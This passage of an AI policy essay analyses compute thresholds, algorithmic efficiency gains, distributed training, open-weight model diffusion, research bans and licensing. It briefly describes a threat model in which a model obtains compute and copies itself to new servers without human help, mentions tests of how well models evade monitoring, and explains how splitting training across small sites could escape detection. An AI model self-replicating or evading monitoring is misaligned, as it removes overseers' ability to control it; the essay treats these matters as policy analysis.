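The time it takes for the requirement to fall from C to some lower level L is therefore log(C ÷ L) ÷ log(g).

Estimates of g vary widely. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses a rate of about 3, from research on how well language models predict text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combines the results of many tests into a single scale of capability and estimates a rate of about 6. The highest rate Barnett cites in *The Closing Window* is 60, so far above the others that it is better treated as a stress test than as a forecast.

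| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Years for 10^26 to fall to 10^24 | Years for 10^26 to fall to 10^21 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 10.5 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| 60 | 1.1 | 2.8 |

A thousand H100s can perform 10^24 operations in a month. A single chip that averages 3 × 10^13 operations a second, as a good gaming card can, performs about 10^21 in a year. So at g = 6, a capability that now takes a huge data centre would be within reach of a medium-sized company in under three years. After six and a half years, it would be within reach of a hobbyist willing to run one gaming card for a year. A registry of data-centre chips would not include that card.

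The calculation assumes that g stays constant, that it is the same for small and large training runs, and that everyone has the best methods and data. None of these assumptions is safe over a decade. A common rule of thumb is to train a model on 20 tokens of data per weight. By that rule, 10^26 FLOP is enough to train a model with about 900 billion weights on 18 trillion tokens, while 10^21 FLOP, roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019, is enough for about 3 billion weights and 60 billion tokens. The table implies that the small model will eventually match the large one. It may do so on many tasks, but 3 billion weights can presumably hold only so much knowledge.

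There are also signs that progress comes in jumps. OpenAI recently published its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, finds that this measure has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 until then. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the LessWrong forum, suggests the less dramatic explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then applied two years of research at once and used computing power it had not yet exploited. Loss depends on compute as well as algorithms, so neither account gives a new value for g. But if gw is right, several years of efficiency gains can arrive within months, and a regulator who revises a threshold based on a smooth average could be badly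 late.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The best reason to doubt the faster rows of the table is that many improvements do little for small models. Researchers express an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which is 3 if the old method needs three times as much compute as the new one to reach the same performance. For some methods the gain is the same at every scale, while for others it grows with the size of the training run.

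The transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, is one of the improvements whose gain grows with compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 paper reviewed in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, compared it experimentally with the older design it replaced and found a gain of about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 28-fold at 10^17. The 2025 paper also estimates that the total gain from all algorithmic improvements between 2017 and 2025 was 21,400-fold at the frontier, where training runs grew enormously, but would have been 155-fold for a developer whose compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP.

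A 155-fold gain over eight years is only about 1.9-fold a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found almost the same rate in a separate experiment. They trained small models, with up to 10^19 FLOP, using combinations of the public methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better model designs 3.7-fold. The two effects were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total gain of about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

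At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall from 10^26 FLOP today to 10^24 in about 7 years and 10^21 in about 18. That would give regulators much more time, but the evidence is thin. The two studies used different measures of performance, and their agreement may be partly luck. Both looked at runs far smaller than 10^21, and gains at 10^24 should be larger. Patel and Han tested their models on fairly easy questions, most of them multiple choice. Neither study covers the reinforcement learning that has driven much recent progress. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably also works better at large scale, because weak models seldom produce successes to reward, but acknowledges that nobody has shown this conclusively.

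*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) is less reassuring about small projects. In its experiments with small models, techniques that work at every scale together produced gains of up to 3.5-fold, while techniques suited to large models made the smallest ones worse. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that restricting hardware may slow progress but cannot prevent all of it.

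Forethought concludes that a hard cap on the size of training runs would stay effective longer than a threefold annual rate of algorithmic progress implies, which weakens the case for also banning research on algorithms. That seems right for small actors trying to catch up from below the cap, but it is less clear for a large company working at the cap, because its methods have already been chosen to work well at that size. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that AI companies probably measure their progress every few months. Their training runs grow little in that time, so most of the improvement they measure would still be available if compute stopped growing. Davidson's numbers are illustrative, and he asks companies to publish the data that would resolve the question.

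Suppose he is right and g is 3 for companies at the frontier. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, a developer could in four years train a model that would take 8 × 10^27 FLOP with today's methods. The cap would slow the company a good deal, since it could not also do bigger training runs, but it would not stop capabilities from improving.

### How much compute it takes to invent a better algorithm

A cap might also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. To find out how much, Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for experiments in the paper that introduced each one.

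Most of the innovations took only modest compute to develop. The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations used a negligible number of operations because they did mathematically identical work faster, though some of these needed a large cluster for brief tests. ZeRO, a technique that spreads a model across many chips, needed hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

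Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed under a compute cap. They could have developed about half of them if each project had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, and roughly the same share with a limit of eight H100s per project. Both caps are far stricter than anyone would propose for ordinary research, so caps alone probably cannot stop people from finding better algorithms.

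The study leaves out failed experiments and the later work of confirming that an idea works at scale, both of which can take far more compute than the published result. It also covers only open-weight models. These omissions make research appear to need less compute than it does. But researchers who had less compute would presumably use it more carefully. Among innovations that used a measurable amount, compute has grown about 2.5-fold a year, which slightly favours regulators. Barnett expects the median to reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028 if that growth continues.

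Researchers under a tight compute cap could have invented the transformer, but their models would have gained much less from it than today's do. They might not have noticed how good it was, because, as Forethought points out, the advantage of such methods becomes obvious only as compute grows. This is a problem for any cap meant to be temporary. Ideas can accumulate while it is in force, and some would suddenly make models more capable when a government lifted the cap or someone broke it.

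### The Claude figures

Until December 2026, outsiders mostly had to guess how much compute the leading companies used to train their models. Our World in Data, drawing on Epoch AI's database, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra highest, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and notes that about half of notable models have no estimate. Many of the models without estimates are the newest leading ones.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress. Public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high.

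The figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread about the disclosure. But "most" allows for exceptions, and one commenter, Vladimir Nesov, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more. He guesses 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5. If methods have since become three times as efficient, which is also a guess, a developer could now match that model with about 10^26.

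The disclosure exposes a gap in California's SB 53. A company that has trained even one model above the threshold counts as a frontier developer, so Anthropic would still have duties if Nesov is right. But the state's reporting rules apply to frontier models, and most of the year's Claude models would not qualify. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, outside the rules. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and should cover more of these models, but Anthropic has not said that it would cover them all, and many used "considerably less" than 10^26.

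Anthropic has a stake in how this disclosure is received, since it benefits from a reputation for efficiency. But it also gave up a competitive secret and supports a lower threshold that would cover more of its own models. Whatever Anthropic's motives, regulators learned an important fact about California's threshold from a company's blog post, more than a year after the state adopted it.

### Reasoning and reinforcement learning

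In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and the developer adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that succeed. This can make the model more capable without a larger pretraining run. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3, a reasoning model, scored 149 on a capability index against GPT-4o's 127. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) also reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

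These gains affected the whole industry. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the group's own capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. California counts compute used for reinforcement learning towards its threshold, so developers cannot avoid the law simply by moving compute to that stage. But if an operation used for reinforcement learning raises capability more than one used for pre-training, a model can become more capable before it reaches the threshold.

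Compute used after training does not count towards the threshold. A reasoning model can use a hundred times as much compute on a hard problem as on an easy one, and a modest model that reasons for a long time can sometimes match a larger one that answers at once. The developer has to use that compute again for every question, so long reasoning suits someone who needs a few very good answers, such as an attacker looking for one software flaw, more than a company with millions of customers. A large organisation that relied on long reasoning would still need many chips, so governments could find the organisation by tracking hardware even if its model fell below every threshold.

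### Training across many sites

Chips exchange data constantly during ordinary training, so developers put them in one building with very fast connections. Distributed training reduces the need for this constant exchange. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps. The sites then exchange and average their changes before continuing.

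A model with 100 billion weights, for example, takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and sending it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes 160 seconds. If each training step lasts 10 seconds, exchanging results after every step would make the run 17 times as long. Exchanging them once every 500 steps would add only about 3% to the training time.

In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines in several countries. By the six-operations rule, training it on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of California's threshold. Larger models are harder to train this way, because each site must hold a full copy of the model and infrequent averaging can make learning less efficient.

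Distributing training across many sites lowers the chance of getting caught exceeding a legal compute threshold, but it does not reduce the number of operations, so the model still exceeds the threshold. Performing 10^26 operations in a year takes about 8,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed. A developer could divide them among 80 sites with 100 chips each, none of which would look like a frontier project. Once algorithmic progress had reduced the requirement to 10^24, training would take about 80 H100s for a year, and the developer would not need to distribute them. Barnett suggests that researchers study how much compute it takes to develop methods of distributed training.

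### Followers and leaders

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better algorithms. The "access effect" lets more people afford a capability that already exists, and the "performance effect" lets those with the most compute use the same improvement to build something more powerful.

Leaders usually gain more from better algorithms because their compute is also growing. Our World in Data finds that the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. If efficiency triples in a year, a follower with a fixed budget can train as if its compute had tripled, while a leader whose compute follows the historical trend can train as if its compute had grown about 13-fold.

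Large developers will therefore usually reach a dangerous capability first, and governments will have some warning before it spreads. In the erosion table, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute would need about 4.2 years to reproduce the capability at g = 3 and 2.6 years at g = 6, or less if its budget grew. That could be enough time to fix vulnerable software or stockpile vaccines, provided the leader tells someone what its model can do. The warning helps less if the danger is that the leader loses control of its own system.

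### Repairing the threshold

Regulators could lower the threshold as algorithms improve. At g = 3, it would have to fall threefold a year to keep covering models as capable as those trained with 10^26 FLOP today, and would reach 10^24 in just over four years. Each reduction brings in more organisations, so a law that at first covered a few rich companies could eventually cover university laboratories. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $216 million, 10^25 about $22 million and 10^24 about $2 million.

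This is already disputed in Washington. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this is about a hundredth of the compute used to train the leading models and would burden smaller companies, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). In October he wrote that Anthropic's draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

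Sacks's figure of 10^27 for the leading models fits the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. But Kaplan's disclosure means that some frontier models exceeded the proposed threshold by less than a factor of ten when Anthropic released them, so a threshold high enough to satisfy Sacks would miss them. His worry about small companies will become more justified as chips get cheaper and more start-ups can afford 10^25 FLOP. Whether the law then burdens them depends on how it defines a large developer.

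Lawmakers could instead rely on tests of what a model can do. A test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons remains relevant however little compute went into training it. But someone has to decide which of the many thousands of models to test, and compute is an easy way to choose. Tests can also miss abilities that a user later brings out with better tools. Anthropic's proposal, as Radar Digital describes it, combines tests of finished models with measures of how well they evade monitoring and how much of the company's AI research they do. It also rejects relying on pretraining loss alone. Pistillo and colleagues' filter fits well with testing, since compute would determine who must run tests and the results would determine what happens next. A regulator would still need the power to examine a model that fell below the compute threshold but performed surprisingly well.

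A third approach is to regulate companies according to their size. SB 27, a bill introduced in California in December 2026, would limit how "very large frontier developers" conduct AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that a company would qualify if it had spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past year and had trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP. This spending includes computing and staff, so it covers experiments and reinforcement learning as well as the final training run. A company that found a more efficient algorithm would remain covered as long as it kept spending above the threshold.

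A spending test works well for regulating the leading developers, who are likely to use efficiency gains to build stronger models rather than to cut their budgets. It also exempts the start-ups that concern Sacks. A company might try to avoid the test by splitting its research among subsidiaries, but tax and competition authorities have long experience with that tactic. The test would not cover a small group that reproduces a dangerous capability years later with $2 million of computing. If the compute threshold were lowered, the law would apply to that group, but inspectors would still have to find it among thousands of ordinary users of the same hardware.

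## Models that spread and limits on research

Chip registries and compute thresholds make a dangerous model harder to train. They do much less to limit its use or spread once somebody has trained it, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it, and copying it takes almost none.

### Running and deleting a finished model

A model uses about six operations per weight for each token in training and two for each token it produces afterward, but the larger difference is that training involves far more tokens. Training a model on 15 trillion tokens takes as much compute as the finished model would need to write 45 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. Developers need very large clusters to finish training in a few months, but someone who wants a few answers at a time needs only enough chips to hold the weights in memory.

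Even very large models fit on one machine. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At a common compression level of half a byte per weight, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes. A server with eight Nvidia B300 chips has about 2.3 terabytes of memory and would cost about $58 an hour to rent at late-November prices.

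This gap is a problem for treaties that focus on training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted an agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and allow clusters of more than 16 H100s only in monitored facilities. A hidden cluster of 16 would need about two years to reach the banned level. But 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, have nearly 1.3 terabytes of memory, enough to run a top open-weight model, which takes up about one terabyte. The limit would be effective against secret training, but it would let the owner of a small cluster run a dangerous model unobserved.

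A government could order a developer to delete such a model, but it could not prove to a rival that every copy was gone. Chemical disarmament is easier to verify. Scher and colleagues point out that states have declared 97 production facilities under the Chemical Weapons Convention and that inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of them. A model has no single location to inspect. Barnett adds that tamper-proof logs would not prove that every copy was gone, because the developer has physical access to the hardware and may be the one hiding a copy. He recommends monitoring everything the developer runs once a dangerous model exists, but a copy may already be elsewhere when the monitoring starts.

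Barnett's broad definition of a dangerous model includes models that could do much of the work of building a more dangerous successor, and models that someone could modify for that purpose. The hardest case is a dangerous model that can also obtain computing power and copy itself to new servers without human help. He thinks even an attempt to shut down the global internet might not stop it.

### How capabilities spread

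A capability can reach new hands in four main ways, and governments have different powers over each.

| Route | What the recipient gets | What a government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | The model itself | Test it first and forbid its own companies to publish it |
| Theft | The model itself, at first in few hands | Require strong security; pursue the thieves before they share it |
| Distillation | A new model with some of the original's abilities | Require companies to check customers and watch for large-scale copying of outputs |
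| Independent rediscovery | A new model of similar ability | Track chips, limit training and restrict research |

Open release is the easiest route to block in advance and the hardest to reverse. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor users, ban some of them and withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently removes these options, as the UK's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Anyone who has the weights can often undo the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

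A developer can try to weaken a model's dangerous abilities before publishing its weights. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro in this way, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model still matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June, on three simulated networks with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. Kimi might have done better without the changes, but it is still a very capable hacking tool that anyone can download.

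An American ban on open release would have little effect on its own, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly did not cover open ones, according to an August article in The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The United States could still stop its own companies from publishing a model well ahead of anything China has released, but broader limits would require China's cooperation.

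Stolen weights start out with fewer copies than published ones, so the authorities have some chance of containing them. But they would struggle to show that they had succeeded, and a thief could later publish the weights. Most of a government's influence therefore comes from the security rules it sets before a theft.

Distillation may pass on some abilities better than others. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. That is plausible, since a distilled model can learn only from the answers its developer collects, and American companies block many hacking requests. If so, safeguards against misuse also slow the spread of the abilities they cover.

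Developers can rediscover existing capabilities without a leak, because better algorithms bring those capabilities within reach of more of them. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed the finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year or less. Some of those models may have gained their abilities through distillation, but blocking distillation would only delay the spread of these capabilities.

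### How far open models trail the frontier

Analysts measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Epoch AI calculated an average lag of four months for January to May 2026, and Mozilla estimated 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

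Most estimates of the lag in hacking are somewhat longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* made that estimate in October for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In July, AISI had estimated 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. It warned then that its result did not predict whether open models would match the unusually large jumps that two closed models had made in April. K3.1 Pro provided evidence on that within months, and AISI concluded in December that the gap had broadly held, so the hacking ability available to everyone had risen about as fast as the frontier.

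The estimated lag also depends on the test. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier overall. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests but only 4 to 6 on public ones. The longer estimates are probably more accurate for unfamiliar work, because developers can tune a model for public tests and the questions may leak into its training data.

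All these figures compare released models. Companies often have stronger models they have not released, so the lag behind the true frontier is longer. A government benefits from that extra time only if it knows what the unreleased models can do.

### Restricting research

Limits on hardware and training leave researchers free to find methods that need less of both. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. Scher and colleagues propose such restrictions partly to avoid worse controls, because if algorithms keep improving, governments will eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers or give up on limits.

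Their draft covers four kinds of research:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- methods for training a model across scattered sites
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international body would classify each activity as controlled or banned. Researchers could continue controlled activities under monitoring, but nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

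To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics or now worked on related ones, possibly with a representative of the researcher's own country present. Governments would track where these people worked, place auditors in organisations whose work was hard to distinguish from restricted research, and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also examine the medium-sized training runs that the treaty allowed, where an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

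The plan depends on the pool of experts being small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Officials could plausibly interview that many people every year. A state that recruited them for a secret project would also struggle to hide their absence from public work. However, Barnett warns that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Governments may also keep inspectors out of their classified research programmes.

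The number of people with the relevant skills may be much larger, however. One source for the low estimate is a remark by David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, that he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model with a huge computing budget. Someone trying to get around a compute limit would instead need to be good at finding methods that work with few chips. Barnett's study of pre-training innovations found that much of this work needs little hardware, so the number of people who could do it is probably closer to the 70,000 who attend the leading AI conferences. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could pursue a new approach to AI unnoticed.

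### When AI does the research

Interviews and employment records work because research has so far required people. A data centre with 100,000 chips could run 6,250 copies of a model that needed 16 chips each, which is more than the estimated technical staff of all the top companies combined. The copies might be worse researchers, but they could work around the clock. A project that used them would need only a handful of people who knew its purpose.

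Scher and colleagues designed their draft for weaker systems. They wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much just by running. In September 2026, Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that AI agents could do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days, but that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement was not happening. Human researchers therefore still matter, but monitoring only them to enforce a ban would already miss part of the work.

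Governments would also have to monitor inference. Barnett suggests either looking for forbidden work, such as AI research, or confirming that chips run only approved models. Forbidden work would be hard to recognise, since improving a training method takes much the same programming as many legal jobs. A list of approved models is simpler to enforce, but only in monitored data centres. Once a model that can do AI research has open weights, anyone with a copy can run it on a cluster too small for inspectors to visit.

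Hardware limits would still slow such an owner, who would have few chips left to test the model's ideas. The greater danger is a large company or state that has plenty of chips and can present automated research as ordinary use. Restrictions on research therefore have a reasonable chance of working before AI can replace the researchers, but a much poorer one afterwards.

### Scientific freedom and the cost to safety research

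Scher and colleagues concede that banning research is normally a bad idea. Their legal precedent is the American "born secret" rule of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the start, even if a private citizen produces it. Courts have not settled whether the rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide the question.

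AI research would be harder to restrict than bomb design, because the same work often has both general and specific uses. A better way to train a model on protein data might also improve a chatbot. Under the draft, officials could change which research was banned as the technology developed, and the ban could cover lectures as well as experiments. Cautious universities would probably avoid whole topics that were still legal.

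A register of scientists and their jobs would also be useful to an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They suggest narrow powers, transparency and shared international control as protection against abuse, but these safeguards would have to survive many changes of government. Their reply is strong for anyone who agrees that superintelligence may come soon and that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, but someone who puts the risk far lower has little reason to accept such an intrusive system.

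The ban could also slow the safety research it is meant to make time for. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably usually makes it more useful too, so officials might class it as a gain in capability. Safety researchers would also have to study weaker systems, which may not show the faults of stronger ones. Lehane wants to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safer, and a long halt would rule that out. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be unable to solve the problem or may be untrustworthy, and that it increases the danger to build more capable ones in order to get better help. The dispute depends on whether researchers can learn enough about future models by studying today's, and nobody has shown that they can.

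### Using the delay to build defences

The policy researcher Helen Toner (2025) sees reason to delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, but argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that trying to prevent it forever would be both oppressive and ineffective. In her account, the frontier always takes the most resources to reach, while a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make a virus, becomes cheaper every year. She compares controlling a fixed capability to controlling bombs in a world where they need less and less uranium, until "anyone with a large enough plot of land would be under scrutiny".

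Toner would instead treat the lag between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. She suggests using this period, for example, to help power companies and other essential services improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had earlier called for more attention to adaptation alongside controls on AI itself. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* similarly argues that controls on access depend on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society.

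A lag of four to seven months is enough to repair many software flaws, but not to develop a vaccine or replace a hospital's computers. Defenders can gain time by starting earlier. If they foresee a capability a year before a frontier model has it, and open models follow six months later, they have 18 months. Toner thought in 2025 that this buffer period had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens. She supports lengthening it with modest delays in open release.

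Some defences depend more on speed than on new technology. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Delivering updates faster would give attackers less time to exploit the flaws, and a software company can make that change much sooner than a new vaccine can be developed.

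Scher and colleagues think this strategy will fail in at least one field. Some attacks, perhaps including biological weapons, may remain far cheaper than any defence. Even where defenders eventually have the advantage, attackers may have it first. Toner accepts that very fast progress, or several new threats at once, could overwhelm a society trying to adapt. Her argument is strongest where people already know what defences to build and need time and money to build them.

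Supporters of open models argue that the models can help defend against attacks. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated because a hospital cannot adapt within a week, as a ransomware gang can.

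Open models have other benefits that a ban would put at risk. People can run them privately, adapt them and keep using them without fear that a company will withdraw them. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava plants using a small model that runs on their phones without a signal. Lehane argues that frontier safety rules should not become rules against open weights, since most open models compete on cost, control and speed.

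Most of these uses do not need a frontier model. A rule that delayed publication of only the few models with dangerous abilities would not affect the cassava tool, though it could deprive some defenders of a strong model they can run themselves. That loss seems acceptable for a delay of months if defenders have a plan for using the time. It is harder to justify for a permanent ban that other countries do not share.

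Toner does not extend her argument to AI systems that escape human control, since people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. She thinks chip export controls cannot stop someone with eight chips in a basement, but are much more realistic for limiting who can build the largest clusters.

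## Licensing, mandatory tests and the power to block a release

Nobody can recall a model after its weights become public, so many proposals require a check before release. Under a licensing regime, a developer may not train, use or release certain models until an authority approves. Companies can usually sell other software without approval, but must answer for it later if it causes harm.

In the influential 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, Markus Anderljung and colleagues called for safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers were doing, and a means of making developers comply. They doubted that voluntary certification would be enough, and suggested that governments might have to license the release of frontier models and possibly their development.

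The idea then lost support. After the veto of California's SB 1047, Leicht's *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) argued that safety campaigners had asked for too much too early. Rules against future dangers have immediate drawbacks and delayed benefits, and campaigners who had stressed AI-designed pathogens lost credibility when early evidence showed limited risk. Leicht thought governments should first build expert institutions and fight over binding rules once the risks were tangible. He accepted that this advice was less persuasive if dangerous capabilities arrived suddenly. By September 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI were asking Congress for binding rules.

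### The steps of a licence

Amodei's June 2026 proposal borrows from the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. He compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly.

A regulator first has to decide who needs a licence. Amodei would use a compute threshold. Lehane would cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and match their duties to what their models can do. Others would regulate uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis, rather than models. A 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, raises serious objections to both approaches and warns that rules on uses can be much more onerous than rules on models. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, criticised the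 early threshold proposals because they set the line just above the largest model then in use, which exempted everything already on the market.

The regulator must also choose when to require approval. An article in Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, describes three options: when a developer assembles a large cluster, when it trains a model, and when it deploys one. When the cluster is being assembled, there is no model to examine, so officials can judge only the company's plans and security. At deployment they can test the finished model, but the developer has already spent the money to build it and may have been using it for months. The campaign group ControlAI wants licences to apply before, during and after development.

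The developer then submits its evidence, which for a release licence would probably include access to the model, the results of the company's own tests and a description of its safeguards. Amodei would also require strong security for the weights, tested regularly by hired experts who try to break in.

To check that evidence, Amodei would accept either a government agency or private firms that the government authorises and inspects. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* considers giving the job to CAISI, the federal testing centre. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, as BIS does, and could use classified information more easily than a private firm. It already has some experience, since several companies agreed to let it evaluate models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Private testers might find it easier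 to hire scarce experts, but a tester that needs repeat business from developers has a reason to be lenient. ControlAI's plan to fund the regulator through industry fees, like those the US drug regulator charges, would carry a milder form of the same risk.

Finally, the government has to be able to refuse a release. Under Amodei's plan, it could block or reverse one, but only over four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the others). *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have the government go to court to halt a model. Going to court takes longer, but it lets the developer answer the government's evidence before a judge. A company can quickly withdraw a model that runs on its own servers by cutting off access.

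Amodei expects this regime to eventually become too weak. He thinks governments may need more aggressive measures if AI systems come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft, but he would not write those rules yet.

### OpenAI's position and the question of who should legislate

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposed a national framework built on existing state laws, with a stronger CAISI. In September Lehane urged Congress to pass mandatory rules before it adjourned. The rules would include common tests, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, incident reports and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. Lehane also wants governments to agree on safety conditions under which development should slow or stop. But he does not explain who would order a company to stop, whereas Amodei would explicitly give the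 government the power to block deployment.

Khan (2026) closely reads the blueprint in a paper of the same title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, and finds that the blueprint's evaluations, audits and reports depend on unstated prerequisites. For example, an audit is of little use until somebody decides what the auditor should check and what counts as failing.

Martin and Kelly (2026), two legal scholars, are more optimistic about how far such checks could go. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published by the website Just Security, they argue that governments can constrain both the development and the deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If they are right, a licence could set conditions on training as well as release, but this would require much deeper access to companies than testing a finished model does.

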